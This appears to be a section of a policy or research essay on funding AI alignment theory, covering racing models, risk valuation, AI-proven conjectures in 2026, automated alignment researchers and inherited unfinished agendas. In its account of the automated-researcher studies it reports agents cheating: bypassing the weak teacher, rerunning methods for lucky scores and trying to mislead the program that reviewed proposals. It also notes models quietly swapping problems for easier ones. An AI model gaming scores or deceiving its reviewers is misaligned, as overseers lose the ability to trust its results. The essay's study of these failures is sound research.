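*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing developers take 18 months to get through this period, but would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power each devotes to capability research. A five-year theory project that began at the start of the period would finish before the period ends only under the common rule.

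The model also suggests that more safety work is a poor substitute for more time. At racing speed, the developers spend 5 percent of their computing power on safety and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If every developer raises the safety share to 25 percent, that chance falls to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under the common rule. Gan stresses that these numbers are illustrative and based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and that the 75 percent is an assumption. The model also treats safety knowledge as accumulating steadily, so it cannot represent a single theorem that suddenly makes a new method possible.

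If one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. The White House accord does not slow the race in the model, because each developer still gains as much from speeding up as it would without the accord. Gan allows that the accord's audits could reduce risk by increasing safety effort. Auditors who asked for theoretical evidence would give developers a reason to use it.

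A government could go further and cap the monthly risk of catastrophe that each developer may run. But *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a regulator can't promise both such a cap and a limit on delay without knowing the productivity bound, which is the least that safety research will achieve in a given time. For a line of theory that may never produce a usable result, this bound is close to zero. A regulator could therefore reward a finished theorem but could not plan on receiving one.

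### Theory that also speeds up capabilities

A theory of how networks learn might help developers train them more cheaply. A method for making AI agents reliable might make them easier to sell and so attract more investment. Either result would bring the need date closer, leaving less time for every other project.

Suppose 20 equally valuable ten-year projects are under way and the mean need date is 15 years off. Each has a 0.51 chance of being in time. If one of them shortens the mean to 13.5 years, the chance falls to 0.48 for all of them. The expected number of successes across the 20 projects then falls by about 0.7, while the project that shortened the mean contributes at most 0.48 of an expected success. A funder who looks at each project separately will miss this loss.

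In Gan's model, arriving one month sooner at racing speed adds about 0.083 to the cumulative hazard, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 77 percent. A theory that brought arrival forward by a month would therefore have to reduce the hazard throughout the period by about 6 percent to make up for the lost time. This assumes that making research more productive has the same effect on risk as spending more on it.

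Some economists think faster progress can reduce risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), which is about whether a misaligned superintelligence would have reason to harm people, describes an argument that accelerating technology can also bring safety sooner. In Gan's model, faster progress reduces risk if danger comes mostly from each month spent with a risky system, because it shortens the exposure. If danger comes mostly from jumps to new and untested systems, slower progress is safer because safety knowledge has time to build up before each jump. The case against publishing a useful theory is therefore strongest where people fear the next training run more than existing systems.

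### How large V could be

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates what reducing the risk from AI is worth, using the $10 million at which American government agencies typically value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. In his main calculation, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years' time, at most half of which spending can remove. He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even without counting future generations.

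In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate how much of its consumption a society would give up every year, forever, to remove the risk of extinction from AI. It would give up 87.5 percent to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, if growth with advanced AI is 30 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent. To remove a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance of extinction after 50 years, it would give up at least 10 percent at every growth and discount rate they tried. They conclude that the world spends far too little on alignment research.

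These figures are closer to W than to V, because they measure the value of removing a risk, and a theorem might remove a small part of it or none. They also depend heavily on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly people's satisfaction levels off as they grow richer. In Growiec and Prettner's model, with the same growth and discount rates, a society would accept a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction in exchange for aligned AI if the coefficient is 1, but only a 0.28 percent chance if it is 1.5. Both coefficients are within the range economists use, and Growiec and Prettner warn that applying such parameters to human extinction is untested.

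Market prices can't settle the matter, because no traded asset tracks the value of solving alignment. Shares in AI companies come closest, but they rise with capabilities as well as safety, and shareholders can lose only their investment. A security that paid out after human extinction would be useless to its owner.

Instead of using market prices, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, such as an extinction risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. Each run shows the best policy for someone who knows the true values, which no government does. The wide spread in results suggests that research to find out which case is real could be valuable.

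### A large V can justify too much

At $10 million per life, the lives of the 340 million people in the United States are worth about $3.4 quadrillion. A $10 million theory programme would pay for itself if it reduced the risk of extinction by three in a billion. No one can tell whether a programme achieves this or achieves nothing, so almost any proposal labelled as alignment research would pass such a cost-benefit test.

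Jones's model shows what such reasoning leaves out. The best level of spending is zero if

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where T is the number of years until the risk arrives, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. WTP, the willingness to pay, is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, in years of GDP. In the main calculation the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending is five times less effective, it falls to 0.6 and the government should spend nothing, although the lives at stake are worth exactly as much as before.

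The size of W hardly matters to a funder with a fixed budget. A better way to test models for deception and a new definition of agency both aim to prevent the same catastrophe, so a larger W raises the value of both in the same proportion. The funder should compare how much risk each removes per dollar, which for theory depends on its chances of being needed, finished and used.

### If alignment cannot be solved

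So far, q has been the risk that remains after developers adopt a theoretical result. Großmann argues that people who speak of "solving" alignment in effect set q to zero, and that this is a mistake for three reasons.

Human values differ between people and change over time, partly under the influence of AI itself, so there is no fixed target for a proof. Even where people can agree on a target, general guarantees may be unattainable. Whether a sufficiently powerful program has a given property is undecidable, meaning no procedure gives the right answer in every case, and even simple properties of ordinary neural networks are computationally hard to verify. Systems that behave well individually can also do harm together. In one study Großmann cites, groups of AI agents built from models trained on the same ethical principles met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on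 ethics.

The argument about guarantees is weaker than its title suggests. The computational results concern the worst case, and Großmann accepts that developers may be able to solve narrow problems under restricted conditions. Much of the theory considered here has that more modest aim. Debate, for instance, is meant to supervise particular kinds of answer, and heuristic arguments would estimate the probability of a failure without ruling it out. The impossibility results are themselves alignment theory, and a funder can use them to decide which guarantees not to pay for.

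The point about groups of agents is a stronger reason to lower V. A theorem about one model's behaviour may imply nothing about a market or a government in which millions of copies interact, and a very rare failure will still occur often if people use the system often enough. Großmann admits that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so the studies do not show how much risk would remain if the agents were. Even so, a funder who assumes that a theorem would remove all the danger almost certainly values it too highly.

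Großmann wants alignment research to continue, since much of it provides insight into how models fail. But he objects to waiting for a solution, and would rather spend money now on making institutions more resilient to harm from AI. That spending competes with theory for funds. If it works, it will also lower the risk that remains under fallback methods, leaving less risk for a theorem to remove.

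## Waiting for AI systems that do theory more cheaply

A funder who doesn't spend money on alignment theory today can spend it on theory later, when AI systems may do the same work for much less. This is input-cost uncertainty, which favours waiting.

### When a lower price is worth waiting for

Pindyck illustrates the point in *Investments of Uncertain Cost* with a project that pays $3.2 and costs $3 today. Next period the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal chances, and will then stay there. The interest rate is zero. A firm that invests now makes $0.2. A firm that waits will invest only if the cost falls, so its plan is worth

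0.5 × (3.2 − 2) = $0.6

and it should wait. The expected cost next period is still $3. The firm gains only because it can refuse to pay $4.

Pindyck's firm loses nothing by waiting, because his example has no deadline. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are not his, and they add a deadline. Let d be the chance that the need date passes during the wait, which would make the project worthless. Waiting is then worth 0.6(1 − d), so it beats investing now only if d is below two thirds. With a constant hazard rate and a mean need date five years away, d reaches two thirds for a wait of about five and a half years.

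The firm collects its $1.2 only if the cost has fallen, so the relevant d is the chance that the need date passes in that case. The price of alignment theory would fall because AI had improved, and the same improvement would bring the need date closer. Suppose the need date passes during the wait with probability 0.8 if the cost falls and 0.2 if it rises. The average is 0.5, below the two-thirds threshold, but waiting is worth only 0.6 × 0.2 = $0.12, so the firm should invest now.

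Pindyck's project is also barely profitable at today's price, which makes any saving look large. If a result is worth V and its cost is certain to fall from C to c, waiting is better only if

d < (C − c) / (V − c)

The table assumes that the cost falls by 90 percent and that the mean need date is five years away.

| Value of the result, as a multiple of today's cost | Largest d at which waiting is better | Longest worthwhile wait |
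|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.90 | 11.5 years |
| 2 | 0.47 | 3.2 years |
| 10 | 0.09 | 6 months |
| 100 | 0.009 | 2 weeks |

Someone who thinks a theorem would be worth a hundred times its cost therefore has almost no reason to wait for a lower price. A funder with a fixed budget has more reason to wait, because the true cost of a project includes whatever else the money could have achieved, which lowers the ratio of value to cost. The table also leaves out speed. AI systems might finish in months what would take people years, and for a project with a deadline that could matter more than the money saved.

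### Conjectures that AI settled in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that this was the first somewhat famous problem resolved by a language model. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a prestigious Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours and built on earlier human research. On 6 October OpenAI released 377 proofs at once.

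On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

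The amount of human help varied widely. In Alpöge's account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he had Claude work with him on combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and he found the analogous situation for the full problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. But Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, reports that most of the results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt.

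Google DeepMind's work is closer to the autonomous end. In December, DeepMind proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a 1984 prediction about the statistics of class groups, which measure how badly unique factorisation into primes fails in certain number systems. Mathematicians had settled the case for the prime 3 in 1971, but for the prime 5 they could not even show that the relevant average was finite. DeepMind proved that it is exactly 2. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) attributes the work to Cogentic, a multi-agent AI system. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), adds that a second multi-agent system, Aletheia2, took part, that Carlo Pagano of Concordia University was the only human collaborator, and that Cogentic also wrote the proofs of the main theorems in Lean.

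Forecasters had not expected this. Williams notes that the prominent mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and superforecasters gave only a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026. A funder who decided in 2024 to wait and see whether proofs would get cheaper has been unusually lucky.

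However, finding a proof is only part of the work, because someone also has to check it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in the days after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a misplaced minus sign. It had Lean proofs for about 42 percent of the papers, but some appeared to prove weaker statements than the papers did. Johan Commelin, who directs the project that maintains Lean's main mathematical library, said that human experts have to read the code to see whether a formal statement means what the paper says. One topologist complained that mathematicians did not have the resources to check it all.

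Explaining a proof also takes a lot of work. Torres reports that written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and nobody yet understands the whole argument. An AI developer could perhaps rely on such a theorem if its statement were right. But training methods change often, and an engineer who doesn't know why a theorem holds will struggle to tell whether it still applies after a change.

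### Automated alignment researchers

The best evidence on alignment research, as opposed to mathematics, comes from two studies by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) summarises the first, which was on weak-to-strong supervision, where a weak model teaches a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model is only as good as its teacher after training and 1 if it does as well as it possibly could.

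Two human researchers spent seven days refining four promising published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each with a slightly different starting suggestion, a place to run code and a shared forum for results. After five days, or 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The result carried over only partly to other tasks. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had seen, while their second-best made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, they found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher and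 had the strong model choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, appeared in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, one alignment failure at a time from a set of ten that included deception, sycophancy and power seeking. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small models, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The results were scored on public benchmarks, and a separate program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers used another benchmark, which the agents never saw, to test whether the improvement generalised.

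Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on the hidden benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

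Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a fair comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction. The researchers also found 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods. In two thirds of these, an agent reran the same method to get a better score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed proposals.

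In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found about 2,400 training examples that closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model after full training. These scores come from simulated conversations that test for misbehaviour, and nobody has checked whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

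None of this work produced a theorem. The agents were improving fallback methods, so a funder who waits learns what theory costs and may also learn that it is less needed. The April result on Claude Sonnet 4 is a reason not to assume this too early, because a method that looked almost perfect on small models had no measurable effect on a large one.

### Deciding what to prove

In every success described so far, people had already set the target. The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old, and experts had vetted its formal statement in Lean's library before Alpöge released anything. In both Anthropic studies, people chose the score. Alignment theory has some targets of this kind. For example, AI systems can already work on whether prover-estimator debate has a fast algorithm for the estimator, which is a question in complexity theory. Agent foundations has far fewer such targets, because much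 of the work is finding definitions of "agent" or "goal" that are worth proving things about.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this distinction central to their case against relying on automation. They examine a plan, inspired by one that Joe Carlsmith and others have proposed, in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. Some of the tasks, such as proving a theorem, are "crisp", meaning that experts can agree on whether an answer is right. Others are "fuzzy", and the worst of these are the ones where human judgement errs systematically. They include deciding which research directions deserve resources and what a result implies about a system nobody has yet deployed.

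Physicists in the 19th century widely believed, without good evidence, that an ether carried light, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give up the idea. Science usually recovers from such mistakes because later work exposes them. But people who overestimate the safety of a powerful AI system may deploy it before anyone finds the error, and then it may be too late to correct it. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want AI systems that do research to be reliable at fuzzy tasks the first time, and they see little progress towards this.

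Errors in AI-generated research will probably be harder to catch than human errors, even if the AI does not intend to deceive. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For instance, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, where the model under test could read it. And because many agents share the same weights and training data, they will tend to make the same errors.

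Suppose three studies each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. If their errors all come from the same false assumption, they miss it together, and the chance is one in ten. An overall assessment that treats these shared errors as independent will understate the chance by a factor of a hundred, even though each study's 10 percent figure is correct.

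For a theorem, the shared assumption is likely to be a premise. Lean can confirm that a guarantee about debate follows from the premise that the estimator has enough computing power, but someone still has to judge whether a particular trained network behaves like the estimator in the theorem. A formal proof may even make that judgement worse by making an unexamined premise seem more credible.

Anthropic is more optimistic about judgement. It suggested in its April summary that agents which run enough cheap experiments might find by brute force what a researcher would find through good taste. It also hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could be used to train agents for fuzzier tasks. The August finding that human starting ideas did not help gives some support to this optimism. But all of this evidence comes from scored tasks, where an agent soon discovers that it has chosen badly. In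 theoretical work, an agent that picks the wrong definition of a goal may prove many correct theorems from it without ever discovering the mistake.

### Theory as a filter on automated research

The same difficulty gives theory a second use: sorting good automated research from bad. This is part of the case for Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. It brings together researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, which pioneered applying singular learning theory to alignment. The founders include Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. They plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to raise $100–150 million at first. If the early work goes well, they want to be ready to raise at least ten times as much, mostly to pay for running AI models.

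The founders argue that experiments and theory screen out different kinds of false progress, so a group that uses both can safely run more automated work in parallel. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments," but add that their own proofs will be about simplified models and will always benefit from further testing.

Adding a theoretical check after an experimental one can greatly raise the share of sound ideas among those that pass. Suppose that 5 percent of the ideas that agents produce are sound, and that an experiment passes 90 percent of the sound ones and 20 percent of the rest. About 19 percent of the ideas that pass are sound. If those ideas then go through a theoretical check with the same error rates, the share rises to 52 percent. This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. If the theory was built to explain the same experiments, an unsound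 idea that passes one check will probably pass the other, and the second check adds little.

People can also use a formal proof from an AI they distrust, as long as they wrote the theorem's statement themselves. The Lean community checked Alpöge's proof on an inert copy, where any malicious code in the original files could not interfere, and two of the checking programs had themselves been proven unable to accept a false proof. People have no similar protection when an AI advises them about which theorems to prove.

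Resolution's founders know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed on its own, so they want to pursue many. They aim to prove guarantees only under assumptions about training that practice might then approach, not for real neural networks. They accept that today's models lack the judgement of the best researchers, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They are also not confident that automation will work in time. Two of the founders, Irving and Jacob Pfau, co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, so the organisation is almost certainly aware of the objections in it.

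The organisation's timetable is tight by its own account. Its founders think superintelligence may arrive in the next few years, and their example of a short timeline is two to three years, but the organisation would take two years to reach full size. It may also need strong security before AI companies will let it use their best models, and it will compete with other groups for the few experienced people in the field. For a funder, the first $100–150 million buys information about whether automated theory works at all, and the funder can still refuse to pay the larger sum. That is a better reason to pay now than confidence in a particular theorem.

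### How long the window has to be

Waiting works only if there is enough time to find a result, check it and adopt it between the arrival of AI systems able to do the theory and the need date. That period can be too short even if the overall AI timeline is long.

For precisely stated conjectures, the window has probably opened already. A funder who wanted cheap proofs in 2024 can buy them in 2026, and waiting longer would bring a smaller additional saving. For choosing definitions and judging relevance, the window may open very late, because an AI system that could be trusted to steer a whole alignment research programme could probably steer one in AI capabilities too. If the need date comes when AI starts to design its own successors, that window might last only months.

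Suppose, to put invented numbers on this, that capable AI theorists arrive in four years and that the need date follows after a further year on average, with a constant hazard. Finding a result takes them three months, checking it takes six and adopting it takes six. The chance that the window lasts for the necessary 15 months is

e^(−1.25) = 0.29

The chance would rise only to 0.37 if the systems found the result instantly, but to 0.47 if people instead halved the time for checking and adoption. Once AI has made discovery fast, most of the remaining delay is in the stages that depend on people and institutions.

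Under the same assumptions, a ten-year project that relies on people alone would finish in time only if the window stayed open for at least six years, and the chance of that is about one in 400. A funder who believed these assumptions should not pay mathematicians to spend a decade on a proof. If the window averaged five years instead of one, the AI theorists would have a 0.78 chance of finishing in time and the human project a 0.30 chance. That would make the case for waiting even stronger, at least for the part of the work that the AI systems could do unaided.

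### Work that should not wait

The condition favours starting on work that would shorten the later stages. Someone has to write down what an alignment guarantee should cover, in a form that experts can examine and Lean can parse. The Riemann hypothesis took a day to certify largely because this work had already been done. Alignment has no comparable stock of agreed statements, and experts are slow to agree on them.

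Before a theorem is proved, theorists can also work out how to test its premises on trained networks. For example, they can ask what a network would have to do for a debate guarantee to apply, and whether an experiment could detect a violation. Developers can practice adopting theoretical results by using the partial ones that already exist. Defenders of long-horizon research claim that unfinished human work would help AI systems continue it. Even if the systems started their proofs from scratch, vetted theorem statements and tests would be useful.

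The best work to postpone is long proofs of clearly stated conjectures, and experiments that need only patience and a known way to score the results. A funder can still have current AI systems attempt this work now. An attempt is cheap and resolves some of the technical uncertainty, because a quick proof or counterexample would show whether the approach deserves more human time. The funder can try again whenever a better model appears, and spend the money saved on people who can tell which answers matter.

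This advice also carries a risk, because the definitions that people choose now may turn out to be poor and AI systems might later choose better ones. But a small group can draft and criticise definitions for a tiny fraction of what Resolution hopes to raise, so only a few salaries will be wasted if AI systems do acquire good judgement. Somebody will still have to know which theorems to ask for if theorems are all that AI systems produce.

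## The value of unfinished theory

The calculations so far count a theory project that misses the need date as a complete loss. With a ten-year lag and a mean need date five years away, a project misses it 86 percent of the time, so even a small value for unfinished work could change the result. In April 2025, Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that unfinished work has value because AI systems could complete it.

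### Nesov's argument and its assumptions

When AI systems able to do research arrive, people could steer them towards an existing agenda by prompting them with it, even if it is incomplete. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. People can direct the AI better when they already understand the subject better, so any progress before AI takes off is useful. Nesov thinks this applies most to agent foundations and decision theory, which have fewer short-term uses than empirical safety work. He adds that the argument holds even if long timelines are very unlikely.

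Nesov does not list his assumptions, but each step needs at least one.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| AI systems able to do theory arrive before the need date | Enough time remains to find, check and adopt a result |
| Someone gives them the unfinished agenda | Whoever controls the systems values the agenda and can afford to run them on it |
| The agenda steers them better than their own judgement would | The agenda is sound, and people understand it well enough to explain it |
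| The systems turn it into a usable method | They work on it honestly, or people can check what they produce |

A commenter called Mis-Understandings concluded from the last two rows that, before AI assistance arrives, people should build a way to verify an approach and find out whether it is workable. The commenter also argued against handing AIs work that is hard to explain or judge, because people should trust the good faith of AIs doing research less than that of human researchers.

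### What a fraction of the value is worth

The following calculation is original, not Nesov's. Let p be the chance that people finish the work in time, and let s be the fraction of its full value V that it keeps if they don't. Before costs and discounting, the expected payoff is

V[p + (1 − p)s]

| Mean need date | p | Payoff if s = 0 | Payoff if s = 0.1 | Payoff if s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
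| 5 years | 0.14 | 0.14V | 0.226V | 0.398V |
| 15 years | 0.51 | 0.51V | 0.559V | 0.657V |
| 40 years | 0.78 | 0.78V | 0.802V | 0.846V |

Raising s from 0 to 0.1 increases the payoff by 61 percent if the need date is five years away on average. If it is 40 years away, the same change adds only 0.022V, or 3 percent. What an unfinished project leaves behind should therefore matter a lot to a funder who expects AI soon and very little to one with long timelines.

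Nobody has measured s, but it can be roughly estimated by multiplying the chances that each step in the argument succeeds. If each of the four steps has a chance of one half, s is about 0.06. If the first step's chance is 0.29, as in the previous section's example of a one-year window, s falls to about 0.04. Short timelines make s more important, but they probably also make it smaller. s should count only what the inherited work adds, so it is zero if the AI would have found the same definitions unaided, however useful they are.

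A commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, thought short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. When p is close to zero, this means s is about 0.1. He agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but pointed out that working on it takes time away from empirical safety work or governance. A funder could accept his figure and still pay for theory, but only if a finished result would be worth more than ten times what the money could achieve elsewhere.

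He also warned that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas in the AI systems that inherit it, which would make s negative. With p at 0.14, an s of −0.1 cuts the payoff to 0.054V, and an s below about −0.16 makes the project harmful on average. He suggested leaving AI systems with less but better guidance, perhaps on method or verification.

### Who would put AI systems to work on it

Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that an agenda is useful only if AI systems pursue it. He expected that the leaders of AI companies, or AI systems they defer to, would decide whether that happens, so he wanted theorists to concentrate on credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help. He also expected a period when AI could carry out research but not manage it. Companies would then hire human experts to supervise the research, and theorists without recognised credentials or good relations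 with those companies might not get the jobs.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought company leaders would hardly matter. He reasoned that no company had a lasting lead, and that as long as one of the leading companies kept selling its models, outsiders could use nearly the best AI for their own agendas. He advised learning how to use AI researchers well.

Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies control most of the computing power and would keep more of it for themselves once AI could automate research. Outsiders might work faster than before and still fall behind, since alignment has to keep pace with capabilities. Wentworth doubted that computing power would limit alignment research much. Thane Ruthenis gave reasons, including the danger of cyberattacks, why companies might stop selling their best models to the public or sell them only to large, vetted customers. He added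 that if progress accelerates, a 90-day delay could eventually mean a gap as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

### Restricted models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic did roughly what Ruthenis had imagined. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability and offered it only to selected organisations that secure important software. But on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. According to Anthropic, this is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, except that a weaker model handles requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. More than 95 percent of early sessions never switched to the weaker model, and Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Alignment theory is not a restricted subject, so the main disadvantage for theorists outside the selected organisations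 was a two-month wait.

Three days later, outsiders lost access for a different reason. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on both models, and the company suspended the models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Access returned on 1 July.

OpenAI has also used models that outsiders could not use. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that an internal model found the unit distance result in May. That summer, an unreleased version of its Astra model solved ten problems with no progress on their main questions for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI said each solution cost under $2,000 at public prices, but did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. The public models Sol and Fable then proved one of the ten results in ordinary chat windows,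 according to a comment quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. By then, people knew which problem to try and that a model could solve it.

So far, Wentworth has been mostly right. Outsiders have waited months for comparable models, and an individual researcher can afford to attempt a proof. Ruthenis's point about delay still matters if the window is short. In the one-year example, getting a capable model 90 days late lowers the chance of finishing by about a fifth. Teixeira's objection hasn't been tested yet, because it concerns a future in which companies want most of their computing power for automated research.

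### What a successor could use

Research on debate shows how one unfinished result can lead to the next. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater can easily produce a flawed argument but the opponent can't efficiently find the flaw. Prover-estimator debate later avoided this problem for arguments stable enough that small errors in the supporting claims don't overturn the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) showed that this stability is equivalent to a bound on fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from another part of complexity theory, and used the equivalence to design a simpler protocol.

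In their example, a debater called Alice defends a conclusion that is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If she says two thirds do and the conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts must be wrong or fail to support it. Her opponent, Bob, therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of them at random. But if she says only 50 do, a single error is enough to reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rules let Bob win by showing that her argument is this fragile.

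The sensitivity, ρ, is 4 in the two-thirds case. If the argument has d levels of supporting claims, one debate exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so the chance that 300 independent debates all fail to expose the false conclusion is less than 1 percent. Checking the entire bottom level would require checking 99³, or about 970,000, claims.

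This advance depended on a good definition. Definitions may be the most useful thing for people to leave behind, since choosing them may be harder to automate than proving theorems. Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding proposal, says that theoretical AI safety lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks problem solvers.

An **open problem with a checkable answer** is easier to hand over. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, collects several from existing agendas. One concerns FairBot, a program that cooperates with another only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. The original FairBot can search through proofs of any length, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two copies of it cooperate. A practical version has to stop at some length k, and the problem is to find how large k must be for two copies to cooperate.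 Levine suggests starting with a table of the smallest k for particular pairs of programs, which an AI system could compute and others could check.

The wording of such a problem has to be exact. *QED* (2026), a paper on a proof-generating system, found that AI models sometimes changed a problem into an easier one, so the system compares the statement with the original word by word. Problems can also become obsolete. An AI told early in 2026 to find a fast algorithm for the estimator in prover-estimator debate might have solved a problem that debate no longer needs solved, since Bob now only samples claims and doesn't have to estimate whether they are true.

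Publishing a good problem may be enough to get AI systems working on it. Willison quotes a complaint from September that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it first. A funder of alignment theory should welcome that effort, though a mathematician may resent it. The complaint also includes a warning that researchers may stop sharing promising directions, which would leave successors much less to inherit.

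**Negative results** help a successor rule out approaches. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better than theirs if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can query but not inspect. Anyone who wants a stronger protocol therefore has to drop that assumption or find more structure in human judgement.

A **failed approach** is weaker evidence, because another attempt might succeed, but a written account of it can still help. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* covers the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s work on heuristic arguments, and discusses when an explanation of a language model should take for granted that "Obama" follows "Barack". ARC now lists among its goals the related task of separating what a model learns about the world from how its machinery works. MIRI, by contrast, left most of its 2017 programme unpublished, so later researchers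 can't learn much from its failure.

The last form of partial work is **preparing people to judge what AI produces**. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He expects that people could then gain months or years by slowing down, but that emergencies would take up most of their attention. AI might still produce conceptual "slop", and even good AI solutions might be too unfamiliar for people to trust quickly. So he wants people to do much of the thinking in advance.

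A discussion below his post shows how much depends on such people. Christiano wrote that explaining AlgZoo, a set of very small networks, would be a huge milestone for ARC. A reader replied with an AI-written summary of a tool that supposedly explains these networks exactly. The code was private, so only someone with access to it and a precise idea of what ARC means by "explain" could tell whether the reader had succeeded.

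Agent foundations may be the hardest agenda to pass on. In the discussion below *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), one researcher doubted that it was feasible to point other people at the parts of the problem that matter. If so, a prompt probably won't point an AI at them either. Another participant cited counterlogicals, which concern what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. Even listing the properties they should have requires philosophical progress. Nesov's argument is therefore weakest for the research he most wanted to defend, although he could reply that this is a reason to make that research clearer while there is time.

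### AI work on existing theory agendas

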